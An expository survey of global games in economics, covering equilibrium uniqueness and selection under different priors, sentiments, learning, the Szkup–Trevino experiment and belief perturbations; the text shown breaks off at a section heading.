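# Global games with differing priors, multidimensional signals, designed mechanisms and information that arrives over time: when the equilibrium stays unique

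## How a little private noise can leave a single equilibrium

A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees a slightly noisy private signal of the payoffs. In a coordination game, an action becomes more attractive when other people take it too. Depositors face such a game when deciding whether to run on a bank, as do speculators deciding whether to sell a currency and citizens deciding whether to join a revolt. Coordination games often have several equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. For example, it makes sense for depositors to withdraw their money if they all expect a bank run and to leave it in the bank if none of them do. The theory then doesn't predict which will happen.

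Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) introduced a model in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* in which chance draws the payoffs from a class of games and each player observes the draw with a small error. They showed that in games with two players and two actions, only one equilibrium remains as the errors vanish. Morris and Shin (1998) applied the method to currency crises in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, and economists have since used it for bank runs, debt crises and political change. Anand and König (2026) still start from the same basic game when they discuss financial regulation in *Multiple equilibria?*, a review for Germany's central bank.

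In the standard model, all players begin with the same beliefs, each signal is a single number, nobody designs the payments or the information, and everyone acts once. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions. Sometimes the equilibrium is no longer unique, and sometimes it is still unique but different.

### The investment game

Two players each decide whether to invest in a project. Their payoffs depend on the fundamental, θ, an unknown feature of the world that makes the project good or bad. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

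| | Other invests | Other does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Do not invest** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose θ is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Whatever the other player does, investing is best if θ is above 1 and staying out is best if θ is below 0. Economists call these ranges the dominance regions. Between 0 and 1 there are two equilibria in which the players don't randomize, one where both invest and one where neither does. Investment by one player raises the other's gain from investing, so the actions are called strategic complements and the game is called supermodular.

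One way to choose between the two equilibria is to suppose that a player has no idea what the other will do and so thinks both actions equally likely. The player then expects θ − 1/2 from investing, so investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 1/2 and staying out is when θ is below 1/2. Risk dominance can conflict with the players' joint interest. At θ = 0.3, staying out is risk-dominant even though both would gain from investing together.

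Now suppose that θ is no longer common knowledge. Each player sees a private signal x, equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance 1/β, where β is the precision of the signal. Before seeing the signals, the players regard every value of θ as equally likely. This flat prior over the whole number line is not a proper probability distribution, but the beliefs it produces after a signal are well defined. A player with signal x believes that θ is normal with mean x and variance 1/β, and that the other player's signal is normal with mean x and variance 2/β, since the other's error adds to the uncertainty. The player's expected payoff from investing is x minus the probability that the other player stays out.

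Morris and Shin (2000) solve this game in their survey *Global Games* by repeatedly deleting actions that can never be a best reply. The actions that survive are called rationalizable. For example, when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a player whose signal is below 0 expects a loss from investing even if the other player is certain to invest, so investing is deleted at those signals. Investing is likewise the only action that survives at signals above 1.

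In the next round, both players know that the other will stay out at any signal below 0. Consider a player whose signal is exactly 0. The other's signal is equally likely to be above or below 0, so the other stays out with probability at least 1/2, and investing loses at least 1/2 on average. The same reasoning rules out investment at signals a little above 0. The most hopeful belief still available is that the other invests at every signal above 0. Under that belief, investing breaks even at the signal that solves

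x = Φ(−x / (0.1 × √2)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The solution is about 0.148, so a player with a lower signal stays out. In the third round 0.148 takes the place of 0 in the argument, and the bound rises to about 0.245. An identical process runs downward from 1.

| Round | Stay out below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
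| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |

The bounds keep moving until they reach a signal x at which a player is indifferent when the other player uses x as a cutoff. A player who receives that signal believes the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below it, so the expected payoff from investing is x − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 1/2. The only surviving strategy is therefore to invest above 1/2 and stay out below it, with either choice possible at exactly 1/2. This is a threshold equilibrium, meaning that every player switches action once, at a cutoff value of the signal.

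Smaller errors slow the process but don't change where it ends. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the second round raises the bound only to about 0.027, but later rounds still raise it to 1/2. The model needs dominance regions at both ends because they start the process, even if they are very unlikely to occur.

The result extends to a very large population in which the payoff from investing is θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of players who invest. The cutoff is again 1/2. Under a flat prior, a player's own signal reveals nothing about the player's rank in the population, so a player at the cutoff considers every value of l between 0 and 1 equally likely. Morris and Shin call this belief Laplacian, after Laplace's advice to treat unknown events as equally probable. They point out that players can behave as the theory predicts without working through endless rounds of deletion. A player who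 estimates θ from the signal x, treats every value of l as equally likely, and picks the better action will invest exactly when x is above 1/2. This action is right even though the belief about l is wrong away from the cutoff.

### The regime-change game and currency attacks

Most applications use a game with an all-or-nothing outcome. In a regime-change game, a status quo of strength θ falls if the share of players who attack it reaches θ. The status quo might be a currency peg, a bank or a dictatorship. An attacker gets 1 − c if the status quo falls and −c if it survives, where c is the cost of attacking and lies between 0 and 1. A player who stays out gets 0. A player therefore attacks when the probability of success is at least c. A high θ discourages action here, whereas it encouraged action in the investment game.

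When everyone knows θ, a status quo with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody attacks, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. For values of θ in between, there is an equilibrium in which everyone attacks and succeeds, and another in which nobody attacks.

Private signals and a flat prior again leave one equilibrium, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. Suppose that players attack when their signal is at or below a cutoff x\*, and let θ\* be the strongest status quo that falls. At strength θ the share of players with signals below x\* is Φ(√β(x\* − θ)). At θ\* this share is just large enough, so

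θ\* = Φ(√β(x\* − θ\*)).

A player with signal x\* must be indifferent, which means that the probability of success equals the cost:

Φ(√β(θ\* − x\*)) = c.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so the left-hand side of the second equation is one minus the right-hand side of the first. Hence 1 − θ\* = c, and

θ\* = 1 − c.

The threshold θ\* does not depend on the signals' precision β. If attacking costs 0.3, every status quo weaker than 0.7 falls. Precision affects only the signal cutoff, which is about 0.752 when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The Laplacian belief gives the same threshold more quickly. If a player at the cutoff thinks every attacking share is equally likely, the share reaches θ\* with probability 1 − θ\*, which must equal the cost of attacking because the player is indifferent.

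The currency model of 1998 has the same structure with more economic detail. Speculators can sell a currency that a government has pegged, at a transaction cost t. If the government abandons the peg, sellers gain the difference between the peg and the floating rate, which is smaller when the fundamentals θ are strong. The government abandons the peg when the cost of defending it exceeds its value, and that cost rises with the share of speculators who sell. Morris and Shin distinguish three ranges of θ when speculators know its value. The currency is "unstable" when the government would abandon the peg without any attack, "stable" when a successful attack would not cover the transaction cost, and "ripe for attack" in between, where both outcomes are equilibria. They then give each speculator a signal drawn uniformly from the values within ε of θ. If ε is small enough, there is a single value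 θ\* such that the government abandons the peg when θ is at or below θ\* and keeps it when θ is above.

What is θ\* when ε is close to zero? As Yildiz shows in *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, it solves

(1 − a(θ\*)) × (peg − floating rate at θ\*) = t,

where a(θ) is the smallest share of speculators whose selling breaks the peg. The 1998 article prints a simpler equation, in which the gain from a successful attack equals 2t. That equation gives the peg an even chance of falling and so is correct only when it takes exactly half of the speculators to break it. The difference matters for policy. From the simpler equation, Morris and Shin concluded that the total wealth of speculators has almost no effect on the threshold when signals are precise. In Yildiz's version greater wealth lowers a(θ), because a smaller share of speculators can now break the peg, and so the range of fundamentals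 at which the peg falls becomes wider.

An error of one percent can matter so much because an error of any size destroys common knowledge. In the currency model, a speculator knows that the currency is not unstable if her signal is at least ε above the unstable range. To know that everyone else knows this, she needs a signal at least 3ε above the range, and each further level of knowledge adds another 2ε. If ε is 0.01 and every signal is 0.3 above the unstable range, this knowledge holds for fifteen levels and fails at the sixteenth. A speculator who is quite sure that the currency is sound can therefore still worry about what others believe about others' beliefs.

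### What a common prior changes

A flat prior is convenient, but people usually know something about θ before their private signals arrive. Suppose that the players share a common prior, the same starting distribution for everyone, in which θ is normal with mean z and precision α. A player with signal x now expects θ to be a weighted average of x and z, with weights β and α. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, analyse the regime-change game with these beliefs. The condition for the critical share stays the same, the indifference condition changes, and together they give

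√β Φ⁻¹(θ\*) − α(θ\* − z) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(1 − c),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With α = 0 this returns θ\* = 1 − c.

The number of equilibria depends on the left-hand side. It runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as θ\* goes from 0 to 1, so there is always at least one solution, and there is exactly one if the left-hand side rises all the way. Its first term is least steep at θ\* = 1/2, where its slope is √(2π) × √β. The second term pulls the slope down by α. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every cost c and every prior mean z exactly when

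√β / α ≥ 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40.

Angeletos and colleagues write the same condition as β ≥ α²/(2π) and note that when it holds, iterated deletion also rules out non-threshold equilibria. When the condition fails, some combinations of c and z produce three thresholds, while others still produce one.

Because α is squared, the limit on private errors falls quickly as the prior becomes more precise. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5, private errors can have a standard deviation as large as 0.63. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.1, the limit is only 0.025. Private signals can therefore be considerably more precise than the prior and still not be precise enough to ensure a single equilibrium. For example, with a prior of mean 1/2 and standard deviation 0.1, private errors of standard deviation 0.05, and a cost of 1/2, the equation has three solutions, at about 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993. In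 one equilibrium almost every status quo that could fall does fall, and in another almost none does.

In the most aggressive of these equilibria, a player at the cutoff has a signal of about 1.12. That is far above the prior mean, so the player suspects that the error was positive and that most others have lower signals. The player expects about 97 percent of the others to have lower signals and therefore to attack, so an attack has a reasonable chance of succeeding even against a very strong status quo. In the equilibrium with the lowest threshold, a player at the cutoff has a very low signal and expects nearly everyone else to have a higher one and stay out. The prior gives players a good idea of one another's signals, which is the kind of shared knowledge that allowed several equilibria in the first place.

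A public signal has the same effect as a precise prior, because everyone sees it and knows that the others see it. Its precision adds to α. If public information becomes more precise while private precision stays fixed, several equilibria eventually return. Market prices can also bring them back, since they make dispersed private information public. Even where the equilibrium remains unique, public news changes behaviour more than its information about θ justifies. Morris and Shin call the size of this extra response the publicity multiplier and find that it is largest just before uniqueness breaks down. As indirect evidence, they cite Michael Chwe's work on advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Sellers of goods that people prefer to buy when others do, such as computers and beer, pay a premium to reach its very large shared audience.

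### Rank beliefs

The argument about the 97 percent turns on a quantity that economists call a rank belief: the probability a player gives to having a higher signal, or a higher payoff parameter, than the opponent. For the normal model, Yildiz derives a formula for it. In the notation used here, a player who expects θ to be m after seeing the signal has the rank belief

R = Φ(√γ (m − z)), with γ = (α²/β) × (α + β)/(α + 2β).

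In the investment game, a player at the cutoff is indifferent when m equals the probability that the opponent stays out. That probability is the rank belief R, so the equilibrium cutoffs are the solutions of R = m. There is exactly one solution for every prior mean if γ is at most 2π. This condition is similar to the one for regime change but slightly weaker. A ratio √β/α of 0.40 is always enough, and roughly 0.28 is enough when private signals are much more precise than the prior.

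When β grows and the prior stays fixed, γ goes to zero and the rank belief goes to 1/2. Take a prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a player who expects θ to be one standard deviation above the prior mean. If private errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, this player thinks there is a 62 percent chance of having the higher signal. The chance falls to 56 percent when the standard deviation is 0.1 and 51 percent when it is 0.01. A very precise signal narrows θ down to a small interval, where any smooth prior is nearly flat, so a player who knows θ almost exactly still learns almost nothing about whether the opponent's signal was higher or lower.

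In *Crises*, Morris and Yildiz (2019) trace both classic results to this fact. As noise vanishes, players become certain that everyone has a rank belief near 1/2, certain that everyone else is certain of it, and so on. A player at a cutoff must then treat the opponent as equally likely to take either action, and the risk-dominant action is by definition the best reply to that belief. In *Common belief foundations of global games*, Morris, Shin and Yildiz prove more generally, without requiring noisy signals, that players have a single rationalizable action whenever there is approximate common certainty of rank beliefs.

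### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People often say that global games "have a unique equilibrium", which can mean several things.

Uniqueness at fixed noise means that a game has a single equilibrium at a given signal precision. With a flat prior, it holds at every precision in the investment and regime-change games, and with a normal prior, it holds when private signals are precise enough relative to the prior.

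Limit uniqueness means that, as the noise shrinks to zero and the prior stays the same, the probability that a player has more than one rationalizable action goes to zero. A game can have this property and still have several equilibria at moderate noise, as in the example with three thresholds. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove limit uniqueness for any number of players and actions. They assume that actions are strategic complements, that there are dominance regions at both ends, and that higher actions become more attractive as the fundamental rises.

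This claim depends on keeping the prior fixed. Yildiz lets the prior and the private signals become more precise together, at rates that keep γ equal to 1. The investment game still has a unique equilibrium throughout, but its cutoff depends on the prior mean. A prior mean of 1/3 puts the cutoff at about 0.61 instead of 1/2, and changing the prior mean can produce any cutoff between 0 and 1, however small the errors become. Uniqueness therefore does not guarantee that the risk-dominant equilibrium is selected.

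Selection is noise-independent if the same equilibrium is selected whatever the distribution of the signal errors, as those errors shrink to zero. Van Damme and Carlsson proved noise-independence for two players and two actions, even with signals about the whole payoff table. Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (University of Tokyo, 2024) give a short proof for signals about a single number. Let p₁(θ) be the lowest probability of player 2 investing at which player 1 is willing to invest, and define p₂(θ) similarly for player 2. Suppose that deletion leads to the cutoffs k₁ and k₂. Then player 1, with a signal of exactly k₁, must believe that player 2 invests with probability p₁(k₁), and player 2, with a signal of exactly k₂, must believe that player 1 invests with probability p₂(k₂).

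Under a flat prior, each player's belief about the gap between the two signals depends only on the errors. The probability that player 1 assigns at k₁ to player 2's signal being above k₂ and the probability that player 2 assigns at k₂ to player 1's signal being above k₁ therefore add up to one, so p₁(k₁) + p₂(k₂) = 1 for every distribution of the errors. As the noise vanishes, the two cutoffs meet at the value of θ where p₁(θ) + p₂(θ) = 1, which is the boundary between the two risk-dominant outcomes when the players' payoffs differ. In the investment game, both p₁ and p₂ equal 1 − θ, so the cutoff is again 1/2.

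In larger games, a single equilibrium can still remain as the noise vanishes, but which one remains may depend on how the noise is distributed. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner construct a symmetric game with two players and four actions in which different noise distributions lead to different equilibria. Something similar can happen with only two actions if the players are unequal. Morris and Shin describe a currency-attack model with one large trader and many small ones, where the equilibrium that remains depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the small ones.

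## Different priors when private signals are very precise

In the standard model with very precise signals, rank beliefs near 1/2 produce both uniqueness and the selection of the risk-dominant action. Uniqueness requires players to be nearly certain of one another's rank beliefs, and selection of the risk-dominant action also requires those beliefs to be close to 1/2. Players with different priors can meet the first requirement without meeting the second.

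### What uniqueness requires of beliefs

In their common-belief theorem, Morris and colleagues show that approximate common certainty of rank beliefs leaves a single rationalizable action in games with finitely many players. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to very large populations.

In the investment game with a large population, the payoff from investing is θ − 1 + l when a share l of players invest. A player's type fully describes the player's beliefs about θ and about other players' beliefs. A player's rank belief here is the share of the population that the player expects to be less optimistic about θ.

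Rank beliefs near 1/2 are approximately common certainty if, for some small δ, there is a set of types in which every player has a rank belief within δ of 1/2 and expects at least a share 1 − δ of the population to have types in the set. Any player in the set who expects θ to be above 1/2 + 2δ must then invest, and any who expects it to be below 1/2 − 2δ must stay out. If δ is 0.05, a player in the set can have more than one rationalizable action only if she expects θ to be between 0.4 and 0.6.

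To see why, suppose that staying out survives deletion for some players in the set, and consider the most optimistic of them, who expects θ to be m. (A technical condition on the set guarantees that this player exists.) Staying out is a best reply for her only if she expects at least a share m of the population to stay out. Anyone in the set who stays out is no more optimistic than she is, so she expects these players to make up at most 1/2 + δ of the population, the upper limit on her rank belief. She expects at most another δ to be outside the set, and all of those players might stay out too. Hence m is at most 1/2 + 2δ, and everyone in the set who is more optimistic than that must invest. The same argument in reverse gives the other bound.

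The argument does not use a common prior or depend on the number 1/2. If everyone in the set had a rank belief within δ of 0.3, the same steps would leave a single action for everyone except those who expect θ to be within 2δ of 0.3.

Before 2025, economists had no suitable model of beliefs about beliefs for a continuum of players. Balbus and colleagues build one in which a state of the world specifies both θ and how beliefs are distributed across the population, and each belief is a probability distribution over such states. They show that, with strategic complements, all rationalizable behaviour lies between a largest and a smallest equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore unique exactly when every type has only one rationalizable action.

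Rank beliefs can be near 1/2 even when signals are not very precise. Morris and Yildiz study players whose returns combine a common shock with an individual one that does not vanish. If extreme common shocks are much more likely than extreme individual ones, a player who sees a very large change in their own return attributes it to the common shock and has little idea whether other players saw a larger or smaller change. In their model, the equilibrium is unique after large shocks but may not be after small ones.

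### Disagreement about the errors

In *Investor Sentiments*, Izmalkov and Yildiz (2008) analyse the two-player investment game without a common prior. Each player starts with a uniform prior over a wide range of θ, then sees θ plus a small error. The players hold different beliefs about how the two errors are distributed, and they know that they disagree.

Optimism more usually means an inflated view of θ, but precise signals remove this kind of optimism. Suppose a player starts out convinced that most projects are good and then sees a signal that is never wrong by more than 0.01. Unless the player had ruled out the values near the signal, the new estimate of θ must be within 0.01 of the signal. As the errors shrink, two players with very different initial views of θ end up with nearly the same estimate.

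Disagreement about the errors persists as signals become more precise because a player at the cutoff cares only about whose signal is higher. Let q be the probability that each player assigns to the other having the larger error, and hence the higher signal. Making both errors ten times smaller doesn't change which one is larger, so q stays the same.

Each player's q is the probability they assign to the other having the larger error. Under a common prior the two values must add up to one, so with symmetric players each is 1/2. Without a common prior, both players can have a q of 0.7, so that each expects the other to be the more optimistic one. Izmalkov and Yildiz call this a sentiment.

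Now suppose that both players invest when their signals are above a cutoff k. A player whose signal is exactly k expects θ to be k and thinks that the other player will stay out with probability 1 − q. The expected payoff from investing is k − (1 − q), which is zero when

k = 1 − q.

Repeated deletion leads to the same cutoff. The bounds start at 0 and 1, as in the standard model, and now meet at 1 − q. This is reassuring because equilibrium requires players to predict each other's strategies correctly, which is an odd assumption when their priors differ. Deletion doesn't require this, although the players must still know each other's beliefs about the errors.

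| q | Cutoff | At θ = 0.2 | At θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Both stay out | Both stay out |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Both stay out | Both invest |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Both invest | Both invest |

Staying out is risk-dominant at both values of θ in the table, yet players with a q of 0.9 invest at both. As q approaches 1, players invest in every project with a positive return, which is the efficient rule. As q approaches 0, they invest only when investing is dominant. Each value of q still leaves only one outcome, even without a common prior. But that outcome need not be the risk-dominant one, because every cutoff between 0 and 1 arises for some value of q.

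The proof that selection is noise-independent in two-player games fails for the same reason. It relies on the probabilities that the players assign to each other investing adding up to one at the cutoffs, but here they add up to 2q.

A small disagreement can move the cutoff a long way. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each player believes the other's signal is on average 0.0074 too high, then q is about 0.7 and the cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A suspected bias of fixed size also moves the cutoff further as signals become more precise. If each player thinks the other's signal is 0.005 too high, the cutoff is about 0.47 when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 0.36 when it is 0.01, and about 0.04 when it is 0.002.

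Players can even agree that both signals are right on average. For example, each might believe that their own signal is almost exactly right, while the other's is slightly too high nine times out of ten and too low by nine times as much the rest of the time. The other signal's average error is then zero, but q is 0.9.

In the regime-change game, a player needs to know how likely it is that enough others are keener to attack. Suppose that the errors are normal and that each player believes everyone else's signals understate the strength of the status quo by b standard deviations. As the errors vanish, the two conditions from the standard model become

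θ\* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − c) + b).

When b = 0, the threshold is the familiar 1 − c. If the cost of attacking is c = 0.3, a suspected bias of half a standard deviation raises the threshold from 0.70 to about 0.85, and the opposite bias lowers it to about 0.51.

Sentiments of this kind do not matter in every game. Izmalkov and Yildiz point out that in some games a player's best action varies in proportion to what others do on average. In these games the expected difference between the errors matters instead, and when the equilibrium is stable, its effect disappears as the errors shrink.

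A weakness of the model is that it takes q as given. An economist who is free to choose q can explain any cutoff after the event, so the theory is testable only if someone measures q separately. Izmalkov and Yildiz suggest asking people how likely the other player is to be more optimistic than they are. Another problem is that two players who both have a q of 0.7 can't both be right about the errors. If they compared their signals after many projects, at least one would have reason to reconsider.

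### Learning from similar situations

Experience doesn't always bring players back to the standard cutoff. In *Contagion through learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2008), players have no views about errors but still behave as if they had different priors.

Two players play the investment game repeatedly, each time with a new, randomly drawn θ that both see exactly. Since the same θ never occurs twice, they rely on their experience with similar projects. Each player averages the past payoffs from investing, giving weight to projects whose θ was close to the current one, and invests if the average is positive. Steiner and Stewart assume that players also learn what investing would have paid when they did not invest.

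Investing is dominant above 1, so players eventually learn to invest there. A project slightly below 1 resembles some past projects above 1, in which the other player invested. This makes investing look attractive, so both players learn to invest slightly below 1, and then slightly below that. Staying out spreads upwards from 0 in the same way. The process looks like repeated deletion, but neither player reasons about what the other believes.

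Steiner and Stewart prove that, in the long run, players behave as if they were in a different game, where each believes their own observation of θ is noisy and the other player's is exact. These beliefs contradict each other, so the players in that game have no common prior.

The two processes meet at a boundary that depends on how players weigh past projects. Let m be the share of the weight that falls on projects with a higher θ than the current one. When the current project is at the boundary, the other player invested in those projects and stayed out of the rest. If only very similar projects count, the average payoff from investing is θ − (1 − m), so the boundary is 1 − m and m takes the place of q. The boundary is 1/2 if players give equal weight to better and worse projects, and 0.3 if they put 70 percent of the weight on better projects, perhaps because they remember them more easily.

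With more than two players, the outcome can differ from a global game's even if the weights are equal. Suppose, for example, that three players share a project in which investing pays θ if all three invest and θ − 1 otherwise. In a global game with a flat prior, a player at the cutoff has a one-in-three chance of having the lowest signal, so the cutoff is 2/3. In the learning process, the other two players saw the same θ and so acted alike. At the boundary they both invested in half of the similar projects, so the boundary is 1/2.

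### An experiment with more and less precise signals

In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino tested whether real players choose the risk-dominant action when their signals are very precise. The players were 202 undergraduates at New York University, and each played 50 rounds with the same partner. In every round, a computer drew θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50, and the two students chose between a safe action, which paid nothing, and a risky one, which cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded. When θ was between 0 and 100, the risky action succeeded only if both students chose it. Above 100 it always succeeded, and below 0 it always failed.

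Some pairs of students saw θ exactly. The others received private signals whose errors had a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 20. It is efficient for both students to take the risky action whenever θ is above 18, but that action is risk-dominant only when θ is above 36.

The theory predicts that thresholds rise with precision in this game. The prior mean of 50 is high compared with the cost of 18, so a student with an imprecise signal should rely on the prior, expect the partner to take the risky action, and take it even after a fairly low signal. A student with a precise signal should pay little attention to the prior and be unsure whose signal is higher, which raises the threshold towards 36.

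The students did almost the opposite. The table gives the thresholds that Szkup and Trevino estimated from the last 25 rounds. In some sessions, the researchers also asked the students about their beliefs during play.

| Standard deviation of errors | Predicted threshold | Observed, no questions about beliefs | Observed, with questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Several equilibria | 22.1 | Not run |
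| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

In the sessions with questions, thresholds fell steadily as signals became more precise. In the sessions without them, thresholds for the two noisier signals did not differ significantly, but the threshold for the most precise signal was clearly lower. More than three quarters of the students who saw θ exactly chose the efficient threshold of 18. About 93 percent of the students with noisy signals behaved consistently with a threshold strategy, as the theory predicted, but the thresholds were not where it predicted.

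The difference affected what students earned. In the sessions without questions, those with the most precise signals earned an average of 34.5 tokens per round, compared with 23.6 under equilibrium play. Those with the noisiest signals earned 29.7, slightly less than the predicted 31.4.

When errors are small, these thresholds imply values of q, the probability that the partner takes the risky action. A student at the threshold is indifferent if the threshold multiplied by q equals the cost of 18, so a threshold of 27.6 implies that q is about 0.65, and a threshold of 19.2 implies about 0.94. In the standard theory, q should be close to 1/2.

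With the most precise signals, the students' estimates of θ were off by only 1.2 points on average. Their reported beliefs about their partners departed much further from the theory, which suggests that they were not simply mistaken about θ. Compared with the equilibrium prediction, they were too confident that the partner would take the risky action when signals were precise, and not confident enough when signals were noisy.

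Szkup and Trevino explain this with a model in which each player treats the partner's signal as if it were biased by α standard deviations. They assume that α is positive when signals are precise and negative when signals are noisy. This bias is closer to the sentiments of Izmalkov and Yildiz than Szkup and Trevino suggest. They distinguish the two partly on the grounds that all their own players share a prior about θ, but the players in *Investor Sentiments* do too, and a suspected bias in the other player's signal is one of the ways to obtain a q above 1/2. Szkup and Trevino add the link between α and precision, which they chose to fit their findings. They leave open where the link comes from.

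A simpler explanation is that the students may have treated a very precise signal as if θ were common knowledge and settled on the better equilibrium, a possibility that Szkup and Trevino raise. The students' reported beliefs were close to what their partners did, so they were optimistic only in comparison with the theory. The data on beliefs can't easily separate the two explanations, because Szkup and Trevino average beliefs over ranges of signals ten points wide. The parameter q concerns a player exactly at the cutoff, where an error of one point can decide whose signal is higher.

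Some other explanations fit less well. Szkup and Trevino found similarly efficient thresholds when they changed partners every round, so cooperation between fixed partners seems a less likely cause. Most of the models they tried in which players make random mistakes or underestimate how much others respond to their signals still predict that play approaches the risk-dominant threshold as signals become precise. Pairs do coordinate more easily than large groups, which limits how far the numbers apply to a currency market. But Izmalkov and Yildiz cite earlier experiments by Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels in which players in groups of 15 also used lower cutoffs than the theory predicts and departed furthest from it under complete information.

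### Can small changes in beliefs select any outcome?

A small disagreement about errors can move the cutoff anywhere between 0 and 1. Weinstein and Yildiz prove in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* that other small changes in beliefs can produce any rationalizable outcome.

Their theorem uses orders of belief. A first-order belief is about θ, a second-order belief is about θ and other players' first-order beliefs, and so on. The theorem applies to games in which every action is dominant for some possible payoffs. Suppose a player in a model with finitely many types has several rationalizable actions. For any one of these actions and any finite order, there is a type whose beliefs up to that order almost match the player's, and for whom that action is the only rationalizable one. The action remains the only rationalizable one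 after further small changes in that type's beliefs.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate this with a version of Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game. Suppose θ is 2/5 in the investment game, so that staying out is risk-dominant but investing together is also an equilibrium under common knowledge. Player 1 knows θ, while player 2 initially thinks 2/5 and −2/5 are equally likely. If θ is 2/5, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, which replies, and so on. Each message has a 1/2 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. After a long exchange, both players know that θ is 2/5, both know that both know it, and so on for many levels.

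The players still don't invest. Player 1 stays out when θ is −2/5. If player 2 receives nothing, there is a 2/3 chance that θ is −2/5, so player 2 also stays out. If θ is 2/5 and player 1 gets no reply to the first message, there is a 2/3 chance that player 2 never received it and is staying out. Investing then brings player 1 at most 2/5 − 2/3, which is a loss. The same calculation applies after any number of messages.

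If the alternative value of θ is 6/5 instead of −2/5, the outcome reverses. Investing is dominant at 6/5, and a player 2 who receives no message gives this value probability 2/3 and invests. A player 1 who gets no reply then believes that player 2 invests with probability at least 2/3, so the expected gain from investing is at least 2/5 − 1/3, which is positive. The same calculation repeats for each further message, so everyone invests. Players who have exchanged a hundred messages therefore invest in this version but not in the other, although they hold almost the same beliefs in both.

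This result threatens selection rather than uniqueness, since small changes in beliefs can always remove the multiplicity. An economist who knows only finitely many orders of the players' beliefs can't rule out any rationalizable action, and so has no general reason to expect the risk-dominant one.

Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count a change as small only if the players initially give θ = 2/5 a probability close to one. Both versions of the e-mail game fail this requirement, since they start with a probability of 1/2 that θ is not 2/5. Under the requirement, some small changes still make staying out the only outcome at θ = 2/5, but none makes investing the only outcome, so staying out, the risk-dominant action, regains its special status.

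Weinstein and Yildiz reply that this requirement makes sense when there was an earlier stage at which everyone had known beliefs and then received signals. In many situations there was no such stage, and the prior is just a way to describe people's current beliefs. The choice between the two views therefore depends on the application. Traders who follow a currency with a long public record come fairly close to having a known starting point, but citizens considering a revolt without precedent do not.

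### Doubts about how deeply others reason

The arguments so far assume that players can reason about beliefs about beliefs without limit, and that everyone takes this for granted. *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) shows that relaxing this assumption slightly can make several outcomes possible again.

In their model, a player with depth of reasoning 1 has beliefs about θ but none about the other player's beliefs, so they consider any action by the other player possible. A player with depth 2 also has beliefs about the other's first-order beliefs, and so on. Suppose that θ is either 2 or −1. If a player gives 2 a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, their expected value of θ is between 0 and 1, so the better action depends on what the other player does. If the player has depth 1, both actions are rationalizable, and they remain so if the player's beliefs change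 a little.

A player with a depth of 2 may hold similar beliefs about θ and think that the other player is of the kind just described. This player can't rule out either action by the other and so also has two rationalizable actions. Heifetz and Kets extend the chain to players who can reason without limit, believe that others can, believe that others believe it, and so on for any finite number of levels. Some of these players still have several rationalizable actions, as do all players whose beliefs are sufficiently similar to theirs.

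An earlier version, *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2013), applies this to the standard global game with noisy signals. If the noise is small enough, some players have two rationalizable actions even at signals that make one action almost dominant. A sequel, *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté*, extends the result to cases in which limited reasoning is no more than an "extremely remote rumor".

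Heifetz and Kets also prove that, for some classes of models, every strict equilibrium (one in which each player would lose by deviating alone) is robust to small changes in beliefs. Economists could then use other criteria, such as efficiency, to choose among these equilibria, which would be consistent with the efficient play that Szkup and Trevino observed.

One reply concerns the naive players at the start of the chain, whom Heifetz and Kets allow to expect anything of the other player. Many models of limited reasoning instead assume that naive players think each action by the other is equally likely. In the investment game with a flat prior, such a player invests when the signal is above 1/2. The best response to that strategy is to use the same cutoff, so players at every greater depth of reasoning use it too, and no second outcome arises.

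Another reply is that the doubt in these results is small only in the sense that it appears at a very high order of beliefs, where players may consider limited reasoning quite likely. The proof of the common-belief theorem shows that limited reasoning has a limited effect when everyone considers it improbable. Suppose that the players who reason without limit have rank beliefs near 1/2, that they all expect at most a share δ of the population to be naive, and that they are sure of this about one another. The naive players then fall outside the set of types in the proof, which allows types outside that set to take any action. Among the others, only those who expect θ to be within 2δ of 1/2 can have more than one rationalizable action.

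## Different priors when signals stay noisy or public

Once signals are very precise, only disagreement about signal errors, as in the sentiments of Izmalkov and Yildiz, affects the cutoff. When private signals stay noisy, players still rely on their priors, so disagreement about θ itself affects how many of them attack a status quo. This disagreement can also leave a single equilibrium where a common prior would allow three.

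### A population with different prior means

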